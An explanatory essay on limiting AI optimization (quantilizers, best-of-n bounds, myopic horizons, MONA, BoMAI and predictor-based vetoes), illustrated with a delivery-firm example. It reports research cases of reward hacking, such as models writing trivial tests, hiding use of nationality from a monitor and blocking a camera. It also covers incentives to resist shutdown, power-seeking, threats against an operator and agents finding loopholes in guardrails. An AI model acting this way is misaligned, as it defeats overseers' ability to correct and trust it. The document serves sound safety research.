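Drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is known as best-of-n selection. It is popular with language models, where each candidate is a complete answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how likely it is to return each candidate. Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, and let F(a) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a. If no two actions tie, then

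$$P_n(a) = F(a)^n - \bigl(F(a)-P(a)\bigr)^n \le n\,P(a)$$

The first term is the probability that all n draws score no higher than a, and the second is the probability that they all score lower than a. The inequality holds because the rule can select a only if it has drawn a, and the probability that n draws include a is at most n × P(a). Best of ten can therefore make an action at most ten times as likely as it is in a single draw.

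Researchers more often measure the effect of selection by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution:

$$D(P_n \,\|\, P) = \sum_a P_n(a)\,\log\frac{P_n(a)}{P(a)}$$

The divergence is the average, over the actions the system ends up choosing, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. Many papers gave the divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For example, with two equally likely actions, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly right when every action is so unlikely that n draws hardly ever include the same one twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) showed that it is exact if there are infinitely many possible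 actions, each has its own score, and the scores vary continuously.

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 for 10 samples, 8.2 for 10,000 and 15.1 for 10 million. From 10 samples to 10 million, the divergence grows about elevenfold, while the chance of the one-in-a-million action grows about 100,000-fold.

Developers who train language models to score well often penalize this divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. But the divergence is an average, so a small value does not rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a system takes the one-in-a-million harmful action 1% of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution. Its divergence is 0.08, less than the 0.19 that the formula gives for best of two. Yet this system makes the harmful action 10,000 times as likely, while best of two can at most double its chance. Protecting against a rare action requires limiting the ratio for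 every action rather than the average.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a rule with such a limit for a 2016 workshop paper. Her rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. A system that follows this rule is called a quantilizer. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer over the actions the base distribution can produce.

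The limit takes two steps to derive. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer has to divide each one's probability by q to make them sum to 1. Actions outside the fraction get zero. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, this means that Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any harm that the score leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

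$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

Picking from the top 10% of actions multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the harm is.

Suppose ordinary dispatchers propose changing nothing 60% of the time, rerouting 25%, hiring drivers 14.9% and taking the vans 0.1%. Suppose also that taking the vans starts a quarrel that harms the firm as much as losing 5,000 parcels would, and that the score doesn't include this harm.

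| Rule | Chance of taking the vans | Expected parcels | Parcels minus the cost of the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the base distribution | 0.1% | 1,028 | 1,023 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1% | 1,122 | 1,072 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 10% | 1,138 | 638 |
| Maximize | 100% | 1,300 | −3,700 |

The expected loss from the quarrel is 5 parcels under the base distribution, 50 under the first quantilizer and 500 under the second. Both quantilizer losses are the largest the bound allows, because the harmful action is at the top of the ranking.

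Best of ten has the same tenfold limit but averages only about 1,106 parcels, because ten draws sometimes include nothing better than rerouting. Taylor proved that no rule with the same guarantee against every possible harm can have a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The guarantee caps each action's probability, and the quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, working down the ranking until none is left. The original list of three does nearly as well as the quantilizer, with 1,120 parcels and no quarrel. A quantilizer is more useful when there are too many candidates for anyone to vet.

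The proof requires the unscored part of an action's value to be a harm. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee fails if there can also be unscored benefits of any size. Ordinary proposals may be acceptable on average because such benefits offset the harms, but the top tenth may keep the harms and lose the benefits. When such benefits are possible, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

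Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real aim. In one, the aim was to hop forward and the score measured how far the hopper leaned. Systems that maximized the score exploited it in all three tasks, and quantilizers trained on human play did better at the real aim. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of the hopping records clearly beat plain imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey used small networks and at most a few thousand recorded games, so the weaker results may reflect how hard it is to learn from a small slice of the data.

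MIRI noted that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that postponing a brake inspection scores highest every week because it keeps vans on the road, and that ordinary dispatchers propose it 1% of the time. One postponement does no harm, but twelve in a row cause a crash. If the weekly proposals are independent, the probability that a dispatcher proposes all twelve is 10⁻²⁴. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% each week postpones the inspection every time and is certain to cause the crash. If it instead picks from the top 1% of whole 12-week plans, the probability of twelve postponements is at most 100 times the dispatcher's, or 10⁻²². If the harms of the postponements simply added up, weekly choices would also keep the expected harm to at most 100 times the dispatcher's.

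### Conditioning on a good outcome

A conditional predictor can also produce plans without a maximizing loop. The user states that a good outcome G occurred and asks which action came before it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid G) = \frac{P(a)\,P(G \mid a)}{P(G)} \le \frac{P(a)}{P(G)}$$

The inequality holds because P(G | a) can't exceed 1. The probability of the good outcome plays the same role as the quantilizer's q. If the outcome happens one time in ten under the base distribution, conditioning on it makes any action at most ten times as likely.

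A more ambitious request has the same effect as a larger n or a smaller q. At the delivery firm, suppose that the chance of delivering at least 1,100 parcels is 10% with rerouting, 60% with temporary drivers, 99% with the other depot's vans and zero if nothing changes. With the dispatchers' base distribution, P(G) is 11.5%, and the answer is "take the vans" 0.9% of the time. Suppose the manager asks for at least 1,250 parcels instead, and the chance is 0.1% with temporary drivers, 90% with the vans and zero otherwise. P(G) then falls to about 0.1%, and the answer is "take the vans" 86% of the time.

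A demanding condition can also change whose plan the predictor describes. Hubinger and colleagues note that the most likely players of an exceptionally strong game of chess were people in 1990, but almost certainly programs by 2022. Similarly, if a user asks for a complete solution to AI safety that appeared within a year, a good predictor may conclude that the most likely author is a deceptive AI. The predictor would then write what such an AI would write, without being deceptive itself. The formula still holds, but a probability that was negligible among ordinary texts may not be negligible among texts that meet the condition. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the work of people in a world without advanced AI.

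### Low-bandwidth oracles

Another approach is to limit the list directly. The second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only return an answer from a list that people believe is safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If people can't inspect every answer, they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter answers.

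A length limit protects against manipulation, because an oracle can't write a persuasive false report in five bits, but it doesn't help when the action itself is dangerous. Two bits are enough to pick one of four actions, including stealing the vans, so the firm would be relying entirely on somebody having vetted the list.

Vetting each answer separately isn't always enough either. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two halves could form a dangerous message together, even though each is on a safe list. The oracle's reward also has to depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise the oracle might spread a dangerous message over several safe answers, much like the weekly postponements that add up to a crash.

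Armstrong and O'Rourke also warned against questions whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely. If an oracle names a stock as next week's best performer and investors then buy it, the answer has partly caused the result. A short list limits how many outcomes the oracle could bring about this way, but the oracle still chooses among them.

Restricting the answers makes these systems less useful, as Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) acknowledged in offering $1,000 for good questions to ask them. Users can't ask whatever they like or discuss what a question means. His own example got around this by having a low-bandwidth oracle choose one of a million research projects. The users would fund that project and a random one for a year, and reward the oracle if its choice did better. The oracle's answer takes only 20 bits, but the list is too long for anyone to vet closely.

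One entry to the contest came close to the composite system. A program would ask an oracle what a committee of people would recommend next, and then carry out that recommendation. The committee could use its turns to ask "What would happen if the next action is X?" for several actions, and then recommend one based on the forecasts. The entry called this "a kind of quantilizer". The comparison fits to the extent that the candidates come from people's own ideas, but the scheme doesn't fix a value of q.

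### Finding the point where more search hurts

The last column of the firm's table rises from 1,023 to 1,072 and then falls to 638 and −3,700 as selection gets stricter. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) looked for this turning point in language models in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compared best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They proved, under assumptions that cover best-of-n, that as n grows the true value of the selected answer either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the "hacking threshold".

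They suggested stopping at the peak or selecting less strictly. In soft best-of-n, the program draws n candidates and picks one at random, with better scores getting higher odds:

$$\Pr(\text{pick candidate } i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

Uᵢ is the score of candidate i. At λ = 0 all candidates have equal odds, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The tuning procedure needs examples with both the score and the true value. This is practical for common errors, but a one-in-a-million harm is unlikely to appear among the examples.

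Accuracy can fall steeply as the number of answers considered grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model generate up to 512 answers per question and used a separately trained scoring model to choose one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. To identify these, they trained a second network to reproduce the scoring model's internal features on typical answers, and they treated an answer as unusual if this network made a large error on it. With the penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 answers.

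On the hard reasoning tasks, accuracy still fell with the penalty, from 18.5% to 11.0%, but by less than without it. Choosing by the penalty alone did better, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 answers. It is encouraging that the penalty worked at all on other tasks, because the second network had seen only mathematics answers. But these are tests of right and wrong answers, not of harmful plans, and the penalty does not limit the probability of any particular action. A plan to take another depot's vans might look much like any other plan for moving vans, and would then get almost no penalty.

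### Three objections

Limits of this kind restrict good ideas as much as bad ones. If a brilliant plan has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that keeping the whole distribution of answers close to the base is too conservative, because it penalizes all unusual answers alike. Their own penalty gives better results but gives up the general guarantee. That trade seems reasonable when a wrong answer does little harm, but not when a single action could do lasting damage.

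The base distribution may also be harmful itself, which would weaken all these bounds because they are multiples of its expected harm. If dispatchers took other depots' vans 5% of the time, picking from the top 10% of actions could raise that to 50%. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer, even though a maximizer would score well, because doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. That argument weakens as delegating work to AI becomes common and starts to appear in the records of ordinary behaviour.

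Finally, the AI itself may draft the list. Suppose a program searches 10 million candidates and gives the manager the three with the highest scores. This list is as short as the original one, but it has a 99.995% chance of including the one-in-a-million harmful action. The manager can learn little about the search from the number of options on the list.

A quantilizer draws its candidates from a trusted base distribution, and someone has to build the model that supplies it. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. Even a good model can drift if the firm keeps updating it. Suppose the firm repeatedly picks from the top 10% and retrains the generator on the actions it chose. The chance of taking the vans goes from 0.1% to 1% in the first round, to 10% in the second and to 100% in the third. Each round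 obeys the tenfold limit, but the limit applies to a base distribution that the previous round has already shifted. To keep the original guarantee, the firm would have to keep sampling from the dispatchers' old proposals, so it couldn't learn from what the system had since done well.

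## How far ahead the forecast looks

Sampling from the dispatchers' old proposals limits which actions the loop can choose. The firm can also limit which effects of those actions count, by having the predictor forecast deliveries only up to a certain date. The length of time the forecast covers is called the horizon.

Suppose opening a second depot reduces the firm's deliveries by 60 in the first week, while drivers move stock, and increases them by 25 in each later week. Over H weeks, the net effect is −60 + 25(H − 1) deliveries.

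| Weeks counted | Net deliveries from the depot |
|---|---|
| 1 | −60 |
| 3 | −10 |
| 4 | +15 |
| 52 | +1,215 |

When the forecast covers three weeks, the loop leaves the depot unopened. Moving the date in the query one week later makes the composite open the depot and start acquiring capacity, even though the predictor and the candidate set are the same.

Instead of setting an end date, the firm could count each week γ times as much as the week before. The depot is then worth

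$$-60 + 25(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = -60 + \frac{25\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is positive when γ exceeds 60/85, or about 0.71. At that value the weights of all the weeks add up to 3.4, and 3.4 weeks is also where the undiscounted total breaks even. The two methods treat very large, distant gains differently, though. With γ = 0.9, a million extra deliveries a year from now still count as about 4,200 today, which would justify opening many depots. An end date before then gives them no weight at all.

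The end date can be fixed or move. If the loop counts deliveries up to 31 December, it opens the depot only while at least four weeks remain. If it forecasts three weeks ahead every Monday (engineers call this a receding horizon), it never opens the depot, however many years the firm runs the loop.

### Shutdown before and after the date

If the manager switches the loop off after the target date, the score doesn't change, so the loop won't give up anything to prevent the shutdown. The loop let the software licence lapse when the fee was worth 150 parcels, because one week of use gained only 120. If the score counts two weeks of use, renewal gains 240 parcels, more than the fee, so the loop renews. With discounting and no end date, the loop renews once the discount factor γ exceeds 150/270, or about 0.56.

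A shutdown before the scoring period ends still lowers the score. If the manager plans to switch the loop off on Wednesday and the score counts deliveries through Friday, the shutdown would lose two days of deliveries. Thorstad describes a small case in which an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down immediately. Under the theorem of Turner and colleagues, shutdown ranks last in this case at every discount rate.

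Longer horizons do strengthen the general tendency. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources concerns policies with γ close to 1. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) finds that, among all the goals an agent could have learned that fit its training, a larger share favour avoiding shutdown as γ rises. That result assumes that the agent learns one of these goals at random and then faces a situation from which it can't return to anything it saw in training.

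Delay also makes small penalties more effective. In the earlier case with four outcomes, continuing is still the best choice for 70% of random scores under a penalty of 0.05. If the outcomes arrive 20 steps later and γ is 0.9, the differences between them shrink to about an eighth of their original size, and the same penalty lowers the share to 35%.

A short horizon can also change which kind of power is useful. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), greedy policies might tend to gather short-term power, while far-sighted policies might tend to gather long-term power. For the firm, a short horizon could mean hoarding spare vans for tomorrow instead of buying land for a depot.

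### Four kinds of short-sightedness

AI researchers use "myopic" for several different restrictions, and a system can have one without the others.

| What is short | What the system leaves out | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The target date | Outcomes after the date | Plan every step up to the date |
| The search | Alternatives for its own later actions | Choose today's action for its effect in ten years |
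| The training feedback | Rewards from later steps | Act for the long term, if the feedback on each step favours that |
| The episode | Rewards in later episodes | Plan to the end of the current episode |

A loop that compares two actions for Monday by predicted deliveries over the next year searches one step ahead but has a horizon of a year. If its forecasts assume that it will keep maximizing after Monday, they also supply the later part of the plan. A loop that plans every van's movements minute by minute until Friday searches thousands of steps ahead with a horizon of five days.

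Limiting feedback to the current round does not always make a learner ignore later rounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners in a prisoner's dilemma that each one plays against its past self. Defecting always scores more in the current round, but cooperating improves the next round. A learner with γ = 0, which gives future rewards no weight, should therefore defect every time. Simple learning algorithms did, but a standard method called Q-learning sometimes cooperated.

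Many more learners failed once the experimenters added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that cooperate have collected more reward by the time they are compared, so they are copied more often, even though no learner's own training rewards it for later rounds. Running several versions of a one-week loop for a year and keeping the one that delivered the most would have the same effect.

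Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stays in one copy long enough to benefit from its earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulation of a content recommender.

### Distant goals in a near target

Setting a near forecast date does little to limit the loop to short-term effects if the forecast quantity already depends on the distant future. Suppose the firm scores actions by its market value on Friday, measured in parcels. Buyers who expect the depot to add 25 deliveries a week, and value each week's deliveries at 99% of the previous week's, would pay 25 × 0.99/0.01 = 2,475 parcels for them. After subtracting the 60 deliveries lost this week, opening the depot raises Friday's score by 2,415, so the loop opens it even though the forecast looks only five days ahead.

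A later shutdown again lowers this score if buyers learn of it in advance. If they hear on Thursday that the manager will switch the loop off on Saturday, they will expect 120 fewer parcels a week, and Friday's value will fall by 11,880. Preventing the shutdown would keep the score up, and so would keeping the news from the buyers. Less obvious targets, such as cash in the bank and customers under contract, can have a similar effect. These are useful mainly for what the firm can do with them later, so a loop that maximizes either by Friday is accumulating means for the future.

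A learned value function, which estimates the total score still to come, can bring the distant future back in the same way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove that a system can choose one step at a time and still be optimal over the whole future if it uses the rule

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; \bigl( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[V^{*}(s')] \bigr)$$

Here r(s, a) is the score for the current step, s′ is the situation that follows, and V* is the value function of an optimal policy. The search covers one step, and V* accounts for all later steps.

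### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing V* with a person's judgment. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

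At the delivery firm, the manager might judge that a depot will bring 200 deliveries after this week. The loop would then score opening the depot at −60 + 200 = 140 and open it. The loop would not carry out a twelve-week scheme whose first step looked pointless to the manager, even if the scheme would work, because the manager would give that step no approval.

According to the main theorem, when a MONA agent acts, it can gain from influencing the current situation, the current reward and the approval, but not from influencing later situations or rewards. An ordinary agent can gain from influencing all of them. The proof uses a causal diagram to trace which rewards each action can affect. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think that an action will turn out well.

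In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps also trained earlier steps.

In one task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. The ordinary model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

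In another task, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than the finances alone would allow because it had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, which the monitor almost never noticed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the nationality on an application did not change its performance.

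The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the game, but it can block the camera with a box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the original project's released results:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
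| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval was ideal because the experimenters had calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to it, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could perform well without cheating at some horizons, but at the longest ones it cheated again. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. In one three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

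MONA also trained an agent to stop blocking the camera, even though the agent initially did so every time. This suggests that the method changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick. An experiment with simulated auctions was inconclusive because the ordinary agents tried colluding but never settled on it.

The source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden use of nationality came back. They warn that the same could happen if an overseer consulted a prediction market, because traders might foresee that a summary would earn a high reward without pointing out why. This is a serious problem for a composite system, because the loop is maximizing over the long run again if the manager sets the approval by asking the conditional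 predictor how many deliveries an action will eventually bring.

Heath replaced the ideal approval with estimates from simple trained classifiers. The best version never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and somewhat better evidence that it is hard to make useful.

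In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still list MONA among their team's approaches to overseeing strong systems, but most of the effort in that area now goes into debate between AI systems. They note that a MONA agent still has an incentive to carry out long plans if the overseer can foresee the benefits. The method limits plans by what the overseer understands, so it does not set a date after which outcomes stop counting.

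### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a time limit with a physical barrier. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI plans to the end of the current episode and ignores rewards in later ones.

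Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards can no longer change. Gaining power outside would therefore not earn it more reward. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn from the results. These episodes become rarer as there is less to learn, and Cohen and his co-authors prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

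The weak point is the agent's beliefs about its reward. The agent could hypothesize that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two hypotheses give the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But under the second, the agent could get more reward by tricking the operator into having somebody change the memory later.

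To rule out such hypotheses, the design penalizes models of the world for the memory they need during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units has a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model can do its calculations about the outside world between episodes without penalty. Following outside events during an episode takes extra memory, and BoMAI has no need to follow them if they can't affect the reward. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. Their safety theorem is

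$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}) = 1$$

The model that BoMAI considers most probable eventually becomes accurate. With a small enough β, it also very probably ends up needing no more memory than a true model of the world. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, so the model BoMAI uses must then be benign.

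The assumption is plausible, but the theorem depends heavily on it. The evidence for it is that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger simulated environments used more memory. The theorem also doesn't give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe. Cohen and his co-authors argue informally that the agent would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. Nobody could run BoMAI as defined, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds.

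Even a BoMAI with no ambitions outside the room could cause harm outside it, because it is indifferent to what happens after the episode. It could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. The paper replies that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works against an open threat, but not against advice that seems good and turns out to be harmful.

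The delivery firm can't copy this design, because its loop has to act on the outside world all week. A target date of Friday rules out plans that help only after Friday, but gaining control of a rival's booking system on Tuesday could still raise Friday's score. A faster system can do more before any given date, so the date protects against less.

### What a near date costs

With a three-week horizon, the firm forgoes 25 deliveries a week for as long as the depot would have lasted. Research, training and preventive maintenance also have early costs and late benefits. Under MONA, the overseer can approve such investments if it recognizes their value, but the system being trained would rarely learn anything like "Move 37", which top Go players at first took for a blunder when the program AlphaGo played it. In early 2025, Farquhar and his co-authors didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the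 time, because they thought the harm those systems could do was still limited. That judgment depends on how capable current systems are.

The opposite problem is harm that comes after the target date. Suppose that skipping engine services frees enough vans for 40 extra deliveries this month but causes breakdowns that prevent 500 deliveries in the spring. If the target date is before the spring, the loop skips the services. Many ways of delivering more by Friday use up something the firm will need later, so a loop that maximizes Friday's total will tend to pick them, even though it isn't seeking the later harm.

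Other people's plans can make this worse. Suppose a leasing company offers ten free vans this week in exchange for ten years' control of the firm's booking system. A loop that forecasts only one week ahead accepts the offer, and although it has no long-run goal itself, it gives long-run power to a company that has one.

The firm could add a term to the score that measures the state of the business on the target date. If that term is market value, the incentive to avoid shutdown returns. A narrower term, such as a penalty for each van overdue for service, would discourage the loop from skipping services without rewarding its own survival. But it would not affect the leasing contract unless the firm had thought to include contracts too.

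## Using the predictor to veto actions

The firm could also have stopped the leasing contract with a separate check, leaving the score unchanged. In a veto, a person or another program proposes an action, the predictor estimates how likely it is to cause harm, and a short rule passes or blocks it. The rule compares each estimate with a fixed limit, so it may pass every proposal or none, whereas a maximizing loop compares candidates with each other and returns one winner. The number of parcels an action would deliver has no effect on the veto.

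LawZero plans to use the Scientist AI first to veto other systems' actions. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026), it would examine those systems' history as well as their actions and responses. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes deploying a software patch, and the predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the system goes ahead.

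In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing", because it decides whether to release an output in order to avoid danger. It can only stop what something else proposes, but stopping the wrong thing can matter a great deal. For example, the manager's command to switch the software off has to bypass the veto, because otherwise the rule would block the shutdown if the predictor forecast more accidents without the software.

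### The rule for withholding

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the veto an exact form. Designers first describe a harmful event H. The predictor then estimates the probability of H twice: p₁ if the system releases its output, and p₀ if it abstains. The system withholds the output when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

The left side is the increase in the log-odds of harm, with any decrease counted as zero. Designers choose the threshold α and should set it low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

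For the delivery firm, H might be a serious road accident this week. The risk is 0.1% if the vans keep to their usual roads and 0.5% if they take a mountain pass. The log-odds rise by 1.61, from −6.91 to −5.29, which means the odds of an accident grow about fivefold. A threshold of 1 therefore blocks the mountain route, while a threshold of 2 allows it.

| Risk if the firm abstains | Risk if it acts | Rise in log-odds |
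|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.61 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 1, the rule blocks an action that adds 0.4 percentage points of risk and allows one that adds 20. That makes sense where harm is normally very rare and a multiplied risk is a warning in itself, but much less sense where the risk is already high. The paper assumes that withholding is the conservative choice. According to the paper, situations where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis.

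### The most cautious plausible theory

The predictor's estimate is an average over theories, so it can hide a serious disagreement among them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had already looked for a stricter estimate. They imagine a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest risk that any member predicts is at least as high as the correct member's prediction. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the veto should use only those that the data still support reasonably well.

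Say the firm wants to send heavy lorries over an old bridge, and the predictor gives some weight to three theories.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that the bridge fails |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| The bridge is worn | 25% | 0.5% |
| The bridge is cracked | 5% | 40% |

The average risk is 2.2%. The method finds the most cautious plausible theory by going down the list from the most probable theory and keeping each one whose probability is at least a fraction κ of the running total, which includes that theory's own probability. With κ = 0.1, it drops the cracked-bridge theory, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%, and the highest remaining risk is 0.5%. With κ = 0.01, it keeps that theory, and the highest risk is 40%. If the firm blocks any action with a risk above 5%, only the veto with κ = 0.01 stops the lorries.

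The guarantee applies when κ is small enough. Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) the weight it had before any data came in, and T the set of theories that the method keeps. If κ is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action x:

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in T} P(H \mid x, \tau)$$

Because the true theory generates the data, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its weight never falls below δ × P(τ*), which is more than κ. The running total can't exceed 1, so in that case the method always keeps the true theory. The maximum over the set is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

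The condition on κ is demanding. With δ at 5%, κ = 0.01 is small enough only if the true theory started with more than 20% of the total weight. If the predictor started with a million equally weighted theories, κ would have to be below one in 20 million. The veto would then depend on nearly every theory that the data had not practically ruled out, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action. The proof also requires the true theory to be in a countable set of theories. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, calls these two assumptions "the frontier" of the research and not an embarrassment to it.

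Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in 10,000 rounds of a small game. In each round, a simulated player chose among ten actions up to 25 times, favoring those it expected to give high rewards. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the round, so actions with higher rewards were also more dangerous. They compared a veto based on the average risk, vetoes based on cautious theories, and a "cheating" veto based on the true risks.

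With κ near zero, the cautious veto rejected almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned little. With κ near 1, it rejected few actions and the player often died. It also usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At middling values, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So in this game, the proven bound had no clear advantage at settings loose enough for the player to earn much.

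Even the cheating veto let many players die when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. If every action carried exactly that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%.

### Where the proposals come from

Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful, and the veto misses 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. Out of a million proposals, 1,000 are harmful and 50 of those get through, along with 899,100 safe ones. About 1 in 18,000 of the proposals that pass is harmful. The veto also blocks 99,900 safe proposals to stop 950 harmful ones, so a manager who reviews the blocked proposals will find that about 99 in 100 were safe.

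The veto divides the odds of harm by 18 (0.90/0.05) whatever the source of the proposals, so the result depends heavily on the source.

| Harmful share of proposals | Harmful share of proposals that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 163 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 19 |
| All | All |

If the veto's errors are independent, a source that offers only harmful proposals gets one through after 20 tries on average. But the veto may always make the same mistake about the same kind of plan. In that case, resubmitting a blocked plan achieves nothing, but a source that finds a kind of harmful plan the veto misses can get that kind through every time.

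Human dispatchers are close to the top row of the table, and they often drop a blocked plan or ask what was wrong with it. A quantilizer that samples from their past proposals stays fairly close to this case.

A separate AI agent may behave differently after a rejection. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained by reinforcement learning with data on what the guardrail had rejected might find a loophole in the guardrail. He called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless", because no neural network is free of errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) says that designers would eventually also have to build the agents that propose actions, so that those agents don't exploit the guardrail. Bengio thinks a guardrail can work with less computing power than the agent it checks, because it specializes in predicting harm. That seems reasonable for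 familiar harms, but the harm in a very unusual plan may be hard to see without understanding the plan about as well as the agent does.

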